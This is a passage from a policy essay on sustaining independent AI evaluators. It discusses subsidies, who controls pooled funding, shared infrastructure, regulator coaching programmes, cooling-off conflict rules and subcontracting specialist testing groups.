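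A subsidy is the most direct remedy for fixed costs, which fall hardest on small organisations. If compliance cost each of ten evaluators $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $3 million. Split among six developers, that is $500,000 each, not much more than the computing credits OpenAI gave METR for one investigation. The levy that funds most of the PCAOB's work is a precedent for charging those whose work gets checked. The subsidy should cover compliance costs but not penalties for misconduct, because those penalties make inspection harder on careless evaluators than on careful ones.

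Who controls the money matters as much as the amount. Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier developers pool money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum helping to start it. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but if the developers jointly decided who received grants, a critical evaluator could lose all its funding at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This seems safer, although a body that has funded an evaluator for years may be slow to admit that the evaluator's work is poor.

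Shared tools are a cheaper form of help. A small evaluator could spend more of its time on testing if it used a common secure computing environment, standard contracts and ready-made report forms instead of building its own. But if every evaluator used the same test software, they could all miss the same flaw, so it would be better to share the computing environment and the paperwork than the tests.

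Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, coaches small audit firms as well as inspecting them. Its Scalebox programme is for smaller firms that want to improve and take on more important clients. A similar programme could help a good technical group learn to document its work before an inspection counted against it. The regulator might find it awkward to fail an evaluator it had trained, so it would need separate staff for coaching and inspecting.

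Conflict rules may need as much care as inspection. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred an auditor from assessing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months, and from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law forbids an auditor to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit and bars relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. A strict rule is little trouble for a client that can choose from hundreds of auditors, but it can leave nobody to do the work if only two specialise in a given risk. A sensible compromise would apply the cooling-off period only to the people on the project, let the rest of the organisation carry on, and require the report to disclose the connection.

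A specialist could avoid most of the burden of inspection by working under a larger evaluator. An accredited lead evaluator could hire a three-person biology group for one set of tests and take responsibility for the results, much as a lead auditor can use an unregistered firm for a small part of an audit. This would keep scarce experts available without making each of them run a compliance department. The arrangement would fail if the lead evaluator didn't know enough biology to notice a bad test, so inspectors would have to review the group's tests even if they never inspected the group itself.
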